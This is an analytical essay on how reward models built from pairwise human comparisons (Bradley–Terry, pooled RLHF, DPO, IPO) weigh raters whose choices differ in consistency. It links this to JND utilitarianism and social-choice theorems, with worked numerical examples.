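In this example, people notice a difference of 1.2 but not one of 0.6. Only Ana notices a difference between $x$ and $y$, and she prefers $x$. Only Cara notices a difference between $y$ and $z$, and she prefers $y$. Only Dan notices a difference between $z$ and $x$, and he prefers $z$. If unnoticed differences don't matter, $x$ is better than $y$, $y$ is better than $z$, and $z$ is better than $x$. Including the differences of 0.6 avoids this contradiction because it makes the sums equal. A defender of the sum therefore can't justify the unit by claiming that unnoticed differences have no value.

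Differences too small to notice may still have value. *Quality Precision*, a LessWrong post by Ben (2025), compares giving a million people an experience worth 100 points each with giving a million and one people an experience worth 99, when nobody can tell 99 from 100 in a single trial. The first option has the higher total by almost a million points, while the second reaches one more person with no noticeable loss to the others. Ben finds the case puzzling, since enjoyment happens in the mind, and a mind that can't tell two enjoyments apart seems to enjoy them equally. But Ben favours the higher total. Ben sometimes reads from a screen for over an hour before realising that they have a painful migraine, and thinks the pain was bad before they noticed it.

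A comment under the post suggests treating the points as chess ratings, which follow the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model. An experience rated one point higher wins 50.14% of comparisons, so if a million people each tried both experiences, about 2,800 more would prefer the better one than the worse one. In such a model, no difference is strictly unnoticeable, and a difference that one person would almost never detect in a single trial shows up clearly in a large population. This gives fractions of a JND an empirical meaning that they lack in Luce's model. It does not make the fractions matter morally, but anyone who thinks whole JNDs matter has some reason to count fractions too, since they make up whole JNDs.

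### Axioms that cannot hold together

Argenziano and Gilboa's Consistency axiom and Ng's majority criterion each lead to the same sum, and Ng calls both compelling. Alexandrie proves that no society can satisfy both. The proof assumes only that society's preferences have some of the structure of a semiorder, and that each person has three bundles (low, middle and high) and prefers high to low but can't tell middle from either.

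Let the bundles be worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 JNDs to their owners, and consider four ways to distribute them between Ana and Ben.

| Allocation | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Q | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Ana prefers P to Q, and Ben notices no difference, so by Ng's criterion P is better for society. Ben prefers Q to R, and Ana notices no difference, so Q is better for society than R. S differs from R only in Ben's bundle, by an amount he can't notice, so Consistency requires society to be indifferent between them. Society must also be indifferent between S and P, because they differ only by an amount that Ana can't notice. Society therefore prefers P to Q and Q to R, but is indifferent between S and P and between S and R, which Luce's semiorders rule out. Alexandrie adds that the proof also works for Ng's repaired version of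 Consistency, which holds other people's utility levels fixed instead of their bundles.

His other theorem replaces Ng's criterion with an axiom called Indifference Agglomeration. If society is indifferent to a change in Ana's bundle, and also indifferent to a further change in Ben's, it must be indifferent to the two changes together. If both people start at low, raising Ana to middle is unnoticeable, and so is then raising Ben to middle. Society must therefore be indifferent between both having low and both having middle. By the same reasoning, it is indifferent between both having middle and both having high. But raising Ana alone from low to high is a noticeable improvement, and raising Ben afterwards is another. So again one allocation, both having middle, ties with two others that are two strict preferences apart.

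Alexandrie concludes that any derivation of society's preferences from JNDs must violate at least one of the three axioms. Defenders of the sum can keep it, but they must choose when a higher total counts as a social preference. Ng gives society no threshold, so any increase in the total is an improvement. His society ranks P above Q and Q above R, as his criterion requires, but it also prefers S to R even though the only person affected can't tell them apart, which violates Consistency. Argenziano and Gilboa give society a threshold of 1, so their society is indifferent between P and Q, which violates Ng's criterion.

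Argenziano and Gilboa's society also violates Indifference Agglomeration. Moving both people from low to middle adds 1.2 to the total, so society prefers the change even though neither person notices it. This is reasonable if small gains add up, but it is harder to reconcile with their description of indifferent options as "too close to be worth worrying about", since it means that two such differences can together be worth worrying about.

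A reward model built by adding up raters' scores behaves like Ng's society, because training favours the response with the higher score, however small the difference. A developer who uses the sum therefore gives up the "only if" half of Consistency.

### Felt steps and chosen steps

Edgeworth counted pleasure, whereas choices define Luce's threshold, and people don't always choose what would give them more pleasure. Bergström gives the example of deciding not to make a dentist's appointment that would do him more good than harm. His choice ranks not going above going, although going would increase his well-being. Bergström thinks that increasing people's well-being has value in itself, but that satisfying their preferences does not.

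Ng's *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability* gives further reasons to distrust choices as a guide to happiness. Most people expect a large windfall to make them much happier, and think that being crippled in an accident would be worse than being killed. Ng cites evidence that lottery winners are no happier than other people and that quadriplegics are only slightly less happy than people in good health. Someone could make either mistake every time they chose, and their choices would then imply a large number of JNDs between two options even if the difference in happiness was small or favored the option they rejected.

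Bergström's defence therefore doesn't apply directly to reward models. It concerns noticed increases in *well-being*, so using a rater's noise scale as the unit requires a separate argument that satisfying preferences matters, or that raters' choices track how they feel.

Two weights can differ physically even when nobody can feel the difference, but well-being has no corresponding physical quantity. Danielsson therefore asks what a difference in how someone feels could be if they don't feel it. He finds a partial answer in semiorders. If you feel better at one moment than at another, but can't tell how you feel at a third moment apart from either, then the third must differ slightly from at least one of them, even though you couldn't notice that difference directly.

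But a fixed threshold also implies that no moment can feel as good as each of two others that are two noticeable steps apart, and Danielsson thinks one easily can. On a blissful night in a garden with a sandwich, a hip flask and a pipe, you might settle a little more comfortably into the chair and then get a slightly better grip on the pipe, with each change making you feel very slightly but noticeably better. Hanging off the side of a dinghy in a strong wind might feel neither better nor worse than being in the garden, both before the two changes and after them.

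One could insist that a difference exists and that we would notice it if we could hold both experiences in mind at once. Danielsson replies that the same might then be true of the pairs that seemed less than a step apart, in which case there would be no JND. His own explanation, which seems right, is that the smallest difference we can notice varies from one comparison to the next.

Raters of AI responses could easily behave this way. Suppose a rater prefers the second draft of a poem to the first 75% of the time, the third to the second 75% of the time, and the third to the first 90% of the time, but chooses a certain joke over each of the drafts half the time. The drafts fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with one JND between neighbours. The joke does not fit, because the model can't place it level with all three drafts at once. This rater discriminates finely between drafts of a poem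 but coarsely between a poem and a joke, so there is no single noise scale to serve as the unit.

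## What pooled training does with raters who differ in noise

Fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater and adding up the scores would give JND utilitarianism. Pooled training only approximates this. The data don't record which rater made each choice, so training in effect averages the raters' choice probabilities and then converts the average into a reward gap. The order matters because the curve relating reward gaps to probabilities flattens for large gaps.

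Write $z_i = g_i/s_i$ for rater $i$'s utility gap between $x$ and $y$ in noise units, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for the Bradley–Terry curve. If $n$ raters label the pair equally often, the pooled win rate of $x$ is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(z_i).$$

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted win rates come closest to the pooled win rates, and that the match is exact whenever some set of scores can achieve it. An exact match is possible for an isolated pair, one whose scores the model can set without affecting any other comparison, as long as each response wins sometimes. The reward gap is then the log-odds of the pooled win rate.

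### Consistent raters against hesitant ones

Suppose Ana values $x$ over $y$ by 1 and Ben values $y$ over $x$ by 1, so their preferences are equally strong. Ana's noise scale is 0.25, so her gap is 4 noise units and she picks $x$ 98.2% of the time. Ben's noise scale is 1, so his gap is 1 noise unit in favor of $y$ and he picks $x$ 26.9% of the time. Pooled training fits the average of these rates, 62.5%, by giving $x$ a reward lead of 0.51.

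Ben loses because he casts more than a quarter of his votes for the response he likes less, while Ana almost never does. If he cared twice as much as Ana, $x$ would still win 55.1% of the comparisons. He would have to care four times as much to bring the win rate down to 50%.

In a group of three, a consistent rater can outvote two who disagree with her if their choices are noisy enough. Let Ana, who prefers $x$, have a noise scale of 0.1, and let Cara and Dan each value $y$ over $x$ by 1. If Cara and Dan both have a noise scale of 1, Ana outvotes them, and $x$ wins 51.3% of the time. If they both have a noise scale of 0.5, she loses, and $x$ wins only 41.3% of the time.

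| Raters | Sum of utility gaps | Sum in noise units | Pooled win rate of $x$ | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana +1 ($s=0.25$), Ben −1 ($s=1$) | 0 | +3 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| Ana +1 ($s=0.25$), Ben −2 ($s=1$) | −1 | +2 | 55.1% | 0.20 |
| Ana +1 ($s=0.1$), Cara and Dan −1 each ($s=1$) | −1 | +8 | 51.3% | 0.05 |
| Ana +1 ($s=0.1$), Cara and Dan −1 each ($s=0.5$) | −1 | +6 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

In the second and third rows, pooled training ranks the responses in the same order as the sum in noise units, and the sum of utilities gives the opposite order. In the last row, pooled training matches the sum of utilities, although the sum in noise units is still higher by a wide margin for the response Ana prefers. Pooled training and JND utilitarianism can rank the responses differently like this only if there are more than two raters or the raters give unequal numbers of labels. With two raters who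 label equally often, pooled training always ranks first the response preferred by the rater with the larger gap in noise units.

### How hard one rater can pull

Call the amount by which a rater's choice probability differs from one half the rater's pull. It equals

$$\sigma(z)-\frac12 = \frac{1-e^{-z}}{2(1+e^{-z})} = \frac12\tanh\frac z2,$$

where the last step multiplies the top and bottom by $e^{z/2}$. The pooled win rate is one half plus the average pull, so $x$ leads exactly when the pulls add up to more than zero. Applying the same identity to the reward gap $R$ gives

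$$\tanh\frac R2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tanh\frac{z_i}{2}.$$

JND utilitarianism adds the $z_i$ themselves, whereas pooled training first squeezes each of them through the tanh function, which never exceeds 1.

| Gap $z$ in noise units | Picks the preferred response | Pull | Pull as a share of $z/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.12 | 98% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.23 | 92% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.38 | 76% |
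| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 48% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.50 | 20% |

When a rater's utility gap $g$ is small relative to their noise scale $s$, the pull is close to $z/4$, or $g/(4s)$, so pooled training weights the gap by $1/s$, as JND utilitarianism does. When the gap is large relative to the noise, the pull is close to one half whatever the exact values of $g$ and $s$, so raters count about equally, as in a vote.

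Two people's relative influence can therefore vary greatly from one comparison to another. Suppose Ana and Ben have their original noise scales and always care equally but want opposite things. If both gaps are 0.1, Ana pulls 3.95 times as hard as Ben. If both are 1, she pulls 2.09 times as hard, and if both are 10, they pull equally hard. Noise matters most when the two responses are close in value. Such comparisons are probably common, since developers often sample both responses from the same model, as *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes.

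The curve also reduces the effect of extra noise. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, doubling the noise turned 90% choices into 75% choices. This halves the gap in noise units but cuts a rater's pull by only 37.5%, from 0.40 to 0.25.

A rater with a gap of 1 noise unit has a pull of 0.231, and no pull can exceed 0.5, so a perfectly consistent rater outweighs one with a 1-unit gap by a factor of at most 2.16. Therefore, if more than 68.4% of raters prefer $x$ by 1 noise unit, $x$ leads however strongly the rest object.

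*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example just above this limit. In it, 70% of users prefer one option by 1, the other 30% prefer the alternative by $M$, and everyone's noise scale is 1. The first option's win rate is at least 51.2% however large $M$ gets, because there are 2.33 majority users for each minority user, and a minority user can shift the win rate from 50% at most 2.16 times as far as a majority user does. With $M = 100$, users favor the minority's option by an average of 29.3 noise units, but the reward model still scores the majority's option higher.

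Aouad and colleagues prove that when utilities are linear in features of the responses and feature differences are normally distributed, pooled training produces a weighted average of the raters' utilities. Each rater's weight is the average variance of their choices, $p(1-p)$, so confident raters get smaller weights. Ana still has an advantage over Ben, because although she gets less weight *per noise unit*, she has four times as many noise units. Raters with almost no variance in their choices also keep some influence in the limit, because their weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of their utilities, and the product of the two approaches a constant rather than zero. Aouad and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that such users "are ignored". In their own example, the first option would win 73.1% of comparisons if everyone belonged to the majority, and the decided minority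 brings this down to 51.2%.

### A rater picked at random

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, compare pooled training to a lottery that picks a rater at random for each query and does whatever that rater would choose on that occasion. If utilities are linear and the deployed model faces the same mix of queries as in training, pooled training and the lottery have the same effect on everyone's expected utility. With Ana and Ben, half the queries go to each, and Ben makes an error on 26.9% of his. If raters made no errors, the result would be a head count on every query.

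In this lottery, a rater who labels twice as many comparisons as another is twice as likely to get a turn. The developer's staffing decisions therefore affect how much weight each rater gets, in addition to the effect of noise.

The trained model matches the lottery only if it gives each response in proportion to the odds its reward implies. Developers can optimize for reward more strongly by lowering the penalty weight $\tau$. If the original model gives $x$ and $y$ equal probability, the trained model picks $x$ 62.5% of the time at $\tau = 1$, as the lottery does. At $\tau = 0.1$ it picks $x$ 99.4% of the time, and Ben's preference has almost no effect on what people see.

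### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues point out that usually at most one person labels each comparison, so a pair supplies a single 0 or 1 rather than the win rate assumed so far. A reward model can learn a win rate only by treating many similar pairs, labelled by different people, as if they were repetitions of one comparison.

The unit of the fitted reward then depends on both the disagreement between people and the noise in each person's choices, as in Thurstone's case of many observers who judge once each. A reward gap of 0.51 could come from raters like Ana and Ben, who want opposite things, or from raters who all mildly prefer $x$.

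In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including which rater answered and the random error in that rater's judgment. Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the raters find the information slightly annoying, by 1 noise unit, the tanh rule implies that pooled training will favour leaving it out, however badly the other 20% need the money.

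Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair, no method that uses only the pooled choices can always rank options by average utility. Two populations with different average utilities can produce identical choice frequencies, so the proof doesn't depend on the tanh curve or on any difference in noise.

Two proposed changes to training use only which response wins more often, not by how much. Xiao and colleagues suggest collecting several labels for each pair and replacing them with the majority choice, which guarantees the top score to a response that wins a majority against every other. Consistent raters still have an advantage, because with enough labels the majority choice is whichever response has a pooled win rate above 50%. Ana at $s = 0.1$ therefore still outweighs Cara and Dan at $s = 1$.

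Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator replaces the usual training loss with one that counts only how often the reward model predicts the chosen response. They prove that it ranks options by average utility if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with language-model personas calibrated to real people, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But they set every rater's noise scale to 1, so the average is in noise units, and the estimator is best understood as a way to get closer to JND utilitarianism. Without symmetry, it can choose the option with lower average utility. Ana, Cara and Dan in the last row of the table have gaps of 10, −2 and −2, which average +2, but the sign estimator would choose $y$.

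### More than two responses

With many responses, the reward model must fit all the pairs using one score per response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training then ranks the responses by a version of the Borda count. In the original voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Here, a response's Borda count is its average win rate against all the responses. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear and that the model can give each response any score.

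A short argument shows why. When the loss is at its minimum, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually got:

$$\sum_y \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=\sum_y \bar p(x,y).$$

(Both sums include $x$ itself, which counts as half a win.) The left side rises with $r(x)$, so a response with more wins must have a higher score.

The Borda count of $x$ is one half plus its average pull over all raters and all opponents, so a rater's influence on $x$ versus $y$ also depends on how they compare the two with every other response. Suppose Ana is perfectly consistent and prefers $x$ to $y$, while Ben prefers $y$ to $x$ by 1 noise unit. If they compare only $x$ and $y$, Ana's preference prevails, with $x$ chosen 63.4% of the time. Now add ten more responses. Ana places each of them either above both $x$ and $y$ or below both, and Ben places all ten halfway between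 $x$ and $y$.

Ana's choices give $x$ one more win than $y$, which comes from the direct comparison because both do equally well against the other ten. Ben's choices give $y$ 2.91 more wins than $x$, with 0.46 from the direct comparison and 0.245 from each of the other ten. The reward model therefore scores $y$ above $x$. Hesitant Ben outweighs perfectly consistent Ana by almost three to one, so the limit of 2.16 and even the direction of the advantage hold only for isolated pairs.

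Differences in noise can also prevent any set of scores from fitting the data, even when the raters have the same utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben both assign utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to $x$, $y$ and $w$, again with noise scales of 0.25 and 1. The pooled win rate is 85.7% for $x$ over $y$ and for $y$ over $w$, so each of these pairs needs a score gap of 1.79. The gap between $x$ and $w$ should then be 3.57, but $x$ beats $w$ only 94.0% of the time, which requires a gap of 2.76. If all three pairs are equally frequent, the best-fitting scores for $x$, $y$ and $w$ are spaced 1.62 apart.

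*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) cites a general proof that no single Boltzmann (Bradley–Terry) model can represent a mixture of different ones. The mismatch can be worse when raters disagree. Dong and colleagues give an example in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $w$ and $w$ beats $x$, each two-thirds of the time. To fit this, a Bradley–Terry model would need a reward gap of 0.69 for each pair, but the gaps around any cycle must add up to zero. They show that making the reward model better at telling responses apart can expose more such cycles, so it doesn't necessarily improve the fit to pooled preferences.

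### How much average utility this can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with distortion, which is the average utility of the best available response divided by the average utility of whatever the training method picks, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method can deliver as little as half the average utility of the best available response.

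The bounds assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model with the same parameter $\beta$, which is $1/s$. Taken literally, the second assumption rules out differences in noise. We can allow for them by measuring each rater's utility in that rater's own noise units, with the zero at or below their least favourite response, and setting $\beta$ to the highest utility on any rater's scale. The noise scales can then differ by any amount, and the bounds show how far each method can fall short of JND utilitarianism.

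If each person labels only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta/2}{\tanh(\beta/2)}$$

when there are many responses. This is $z/4$ divided by the pull of a rater whose gap is $\beta$, the reciprocal of the last column in the table of pulls. At $\beta = 4$, for example, a rater has 48% of the pull that a straight line would give them, and the unavoidable distortion is 1/0.48, or 2.07.

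Gölz and colleagues prove the bound by constructing a population whose pooled choices look like coin flips. Suppose 2% of people choose a certain response $a$ over any other 99% of the time, a gap of 4.60 noise units. The other 98% choose against $a$ 51% of the time, a gap of 0.04. Both groups are indifferent between the remaining responses. Every pair then splits exactly 50–50, so nobody could tell from the pooled choices that $a$ is best. But averaged over the whole population, the small group gains 0.092 noise units from $a$ and the large group loses 0.039, which makes $a$ 2.34 times as good as any other response.

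This is close to the best that any method can do, and Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. Without fitting scores, it looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in pooled comparisons. With $\beta = 4.60$, its distortion is at most 2.34. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at most 5.5, the square of this bound, and for large $\beta$ it is at least about $\beta$, roughly twice the optimum.

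If the language model has to stay close to the original model, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose 95% of people value three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, at 1, 0 and 4.60 noise units, and the other 5% value $b$ at 4.60 and the others at 0. People would choose $a$ over $b$ 69.5% of the time, and $a$ has 4.1 times the average utility of $b$. But $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does (5.9% against 5.0%), because the 5% strongly prefer $b$. If $c$ appears in the data a hundred times as often as $a$ or $b$, the comparisons with $c$ outweigh those between $a$ and $b$, and the reward model scores $b$ above $a$. This does little harm if the language model can produce $c$. But if the original model almost never produces $c$, training mostly shifts probability from $a$ to $b$.

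The distortion has no upper limit if developers choose the two responses in a pair in a correlated way, for instance by pairing some responses more often than chance would. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models with the same statistical method, shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

None of these bounds covers the sum of utilities on a common scale when noise scales differ. In that case, dividing utilities by the noise scale adds another error. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and noise scales lie between 0.25 and 1, a response that is best in noise units might have only a quarter of the best possible average utility. The guarantee for Nash learning at $\beta = 4$ weakens from 2.07 to about 8.3, which is too loose to be of much use.

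Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal bound to many overlapping groups of users at once, with a model that can respond differently to different groups. Their bound approaches 1 when almost everyone in a group shares a favourite response and the limit on changing the original model allows it. Using people's ratings of four coffees, they simulated one comparison per person, and their method reduced the average distortion in the worst-off group from 1.28 to 1.08. They explicitly assume a common $\beta$, and simulated comparisons can't show how differences in real people's noise would change the result. Grouping people by taste wouldn't remove those differences, because two people who want the same thing can still differ in how consistently they choose it.

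Worst cases may also be rare. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each participant in four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Their benchmark was the highest achievable sum of these fitted utilities, which are in noise units. When raters are very consistent, pooled training approaches a lottery in which each person has one vote. This lottery lost only a limited fraction of the benchmark sum, because the data contained few cases where a minority with strong preferences opposed a majority with weak ones. On the chatbot data, from 2,387 annotators, pooled training left some people worse off than a coin toss between the two responses would have. Maximising the sum in noise units did too, so correcting for the tanh curve wouldn't by itself protect them.

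## Unanimous choices and unbounded reward gaps

If raters pick $x$ over $y$ every time, the odds are infinite and so is their logarithm. After $n$ choices for $x$ and none for $y$, the pair adds

$$n\log\left(1+e^{-R}\right)$$

to the total loss, where $R$ is the reward gap. Per choice, this is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It keeps falling as $R$ grows, so no finite gap fits best. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another five times in a row. The best-fitting chance of winning is exactly 1, which is a poor prediction, because the loser could still win the sixth game.

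For the same reason, the Fullerton–Cattell rule exempts differences that people always notice. In pooled training, one perfectly consistent rater does limited damage because no rater's pull can exceed one half. JND utilitarianism has no such limit. If Ana always picks $x$ and Ben picks $y$ 99% of the time, her reward gap is infinite and his is 4.60, so Ana alone decides the outcome. If Ben also always picks $y$, the sum of their gaps is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

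### Ford's condition

In 1957, Lester Ford worked out when the Bradley–Terry model has a finite best fit. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, states the condition in two equivalent ways. The first is that whenever we divide the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must beat an item in the other. The second is that if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we must be able to follow arrows from any item to any other.

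If group A wins every comparison with group B, adding 1 to every score in A lowers the loss, because every gap between the groups shifts by 1 in A's favor while the gaps inside each group stay the same. We can repeat this forever. If nobody compared the two groups, the shift leaves the loss unchanged, and the data don't determine the gap between them.

Suppose raters compare each pair of three responses once. If $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$, the choices form a cycle, so Ford's condition holds, and the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If $a$ beats $c$ instead, $a$ never loses, so the condition fails. Changing that one choice moves the fitted gap between $a$ and $b$ from zero to infinity.

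The condition can also fail for only some of the items. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows that the fitted probability for each pair depends on the chains of wins between the two items. If chains run both ways, the probability is strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, it is 1 for the item at the start of the chain. If there is no chain, any probability fits equally well. So if $x$ and $y$ have each beaten the other once and both always beat $w$, the fitted rewards of $x$ and $y$ are equal and infinitely far above that of $w$.

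A reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so it usually can't change one response's score independently of the rest. The gaps between scores can still grow without bound. If some setting of the parameters scores the chosen response above the rejected one in every training comparison (statisticians call such data separable), and the model can scale its scores up, then doubling every score lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further.

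### Where a finite gap comes from

Every developer ends up with finite scores, so something in the fitting procedure must have stopped them from growing. The oldest correction adds half a win to each side. After $n$ unanimous choices the gap is then

$$\log\frac{n+0.5}{0.5}=\log(2n+1),$$

which is 3.04 for 10 choices and 7.60 for 1,000.

Glickman suggests choosing how much of a win to add by asking how likely a player who has beaten an opponent once is to beat them again, if we know nothing else about either player. Adding half a win corresponds to an answer of 75%, so one choice by one rater counts as exactly one JND. Someone who answers 99% should add only 1/98 of a win.

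Another method, ridge regularisation, subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood. Label smoothing treats each recorded choice as slightly uncertain. With 10% smoothing, each recorded win for $x$ counts as 90% of a win and 10% of a loss, so the gap stops at $\log 9$, or about 2.20, however many choices there are.

| Correction | Gap after 1 choice | After 10 | After 1,000 |
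|---|---|---|---|
| None | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Half a win to each side | 1.10 | 3.04 | 7.60 |
| 1/98 of a win to each side | 4.60 | 6.89 | 11.49 |
| Ridge, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.63 | 3.36 | 7.23 |
| Label smoothing at 10% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Developers can also limit the gap by stopping training early. With plain gradient descent on one unanimous pair, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it.

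These are reasonable ways to make predictions. With plenty of data and imperfect agreement, all of them except label smoothing have little effect on the result, but when choices are unanimous they determine it. Suppose Ana always picks $x$ in 1,000 comparisons and Ben always picks $y$ in 10. If the developer fits each rater separately, adds half a win to each side and sums the gaps, $x$ leads by 4.56. With label smoothing, the two responses tie. The first result favours Ana because she answered more often, which isn't evidence that she cares more.

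### A penalty that stops working

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that skips the reward model and treats the change in a response's log-probability, multiplied by the penalty weight $\tau$, as the reward. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues argued that when choices are unanimous, the penalty fails to keep the model close to its starting point.

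Training multiplies the original model's odds of $x$ over $y$ by $\exp(R/\tau)$. If the reward gap $R$ is finite, a stronger penalty $\tau$ keeps the model closer to the original. If $R$ is infinite, the factor is infinite for every $\tau$, and $y$ ends up with probability zero. This can happen even when raters disagree, because a small set of labels may still be unanimous. If raters prefer $x$ 80% of the time, three labels will all favour $x$ in 51% of cases, and a pair with only one label always counts as unanimous.

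Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues thought ordinary RLHF was less exposed to this problem, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from getting near the infinite scores that would fit the comparisons best. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it loses that protection.

Their fix, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the choice probability itself. If the data contain only $x$ and $y$, sampled equally often, and $x$ wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons, the reward gap becomes $p-\tfrac12$. This is the quantity that the analysis of pooled training called a rater's pull, and it can't exceed one half. A model that starts with equal probabilities and sees $x$ win every time should then end up choosing $x$ with probability

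$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/(2\tau)}},$$

which is 99% at $\tau=0.1$, 62% at $\tau=1$ and 51% at $\tau=10$, so the penalty works again.

They tested DPO and IPO on three ordered responses, with one comparison per pair, so that $a$ never lost. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on $a$ at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed close to the original model when the penalty was strong. They expected the opposite failure to be more common in real data, where many responses appear only once or twice and never win, so their probability is pushed towards zero.

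Work since then has supported the mathematics but changed the practical picture. The argument describes the minimum of the loss, and real training stops before reaching it. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* supposes that a pair stops affecting the model once its gradient falls below some small tolerance $\kappa$. The reward gap at that point is

$$R=\log\left(\frac{\tau}{\kappa}-1\right),$$

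if we set the noise scale to 1. When $\tau$ is below $2\kappa$, the gradient is too small from the start and the model barely moves. So weakening the penalty eventually has the reverse of its intended effect. In runs with a four-billion-parameter model, for which the fitted tolerance was about 0.0006, the distance from the original model was 0.54 per token at a penalty setting of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, but almost nothing at 0.0005. The formula gives reward gaps of 2.75 and 0.85 for the first two settings. Both numbers depend on when learning stalled as well as on what the raters chose.

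Limited model capacity also matters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO, like reward-model training, finds the closest achievable match to the choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If a model can't separate all the pairs, fitting some more closely means fitting others less closely, and the developer's sampling affects this trade-off. IPO also depends on sampling, since its reward is a response's average win rate against the other responses in the data. Its dependence is easier to analyse because, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes, IPO's optimum has an explicit formula, while DPO's is generally defined only by an equation it must satisfy.

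The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that with no penalty, people who prefer a lower-scoring response get nothing. Developers have good reason to prevent that, but bounding the reward gap doesn't recover the missing information about how much the raters cared. With two responses, IPO gives every unanimous preference a gap of exactly one half, whether the raters' preference was strong or slight.

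### Easy to see or important

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to a response. One fixes only an obvious spelling error. The other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. Raters would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

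In principle, different choice frequencies imply different utility gaps under the model, even near 100%. Suppose the spelling error lowers a rater's utility by 1 unit, the dangerous advice lowers it by 1,000, and the noise scale is 0.1 for both. The gaps are then 10 and 10,000 noise units. The rater would pick the misspelt response about once in 22,000 comparisons and the dangerous one never. But if a developer collects 1,000 choices on each pair, there is a 96% chance that both records will be unanimous, and adding half a win then gives both pairs a gap of 7.60 noise units.

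Collecting more choices won't help much if raters are sometimes inattentive. A rater who clicks at random on 1% of comparisons picks the better response about 99.5% of the time, for both the spelling error and the medical advice. The fitted gaps are 5.28 and 5.29, respectively, and mostly measure this inattention.

Thurstone's full equation explains how such a small difference can produce near-unanimity. If two responses have the same dispersion $\sigma$ and their fluctuations have correlation $\rho$, their difference has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. Two copies of an answer that differ in a single word have a correlation close to 1, because the rater's mood affects their opinion of both copies equally. At $\rho=0.9999$, the noise is a hundredth of what it would be for unrelated responses. A quality gap that would let the better of two unrelated responses win 51% of comparisons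 then lets the better copy win more than 99%. Unanimity therefore shows that a difference is easy to see, which can be because the responses are otherwise identical.

The size of the difference matters whenever training has to trade one improvement against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, model A corrects a medical error worth 100 units, and model B is better on two other prompts by 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is much better overall. Whitfill and Slocum also found such trade-offs in practice. They tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, and the loss ended higher than it started on 27% of the prompts.

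This problem can arise without any disagreement between people, since Whitfill and Slocum consider only a single developer's preferences. They prove that no training method can always find the preferred model from comparisons alone. The theorem assumes that each label reports only which response is better, so it doesn't rule out learning from how often raters waver. Their argument against learning this way relies on the spelling example and the fact that real datasets usually contain one choice per pair.

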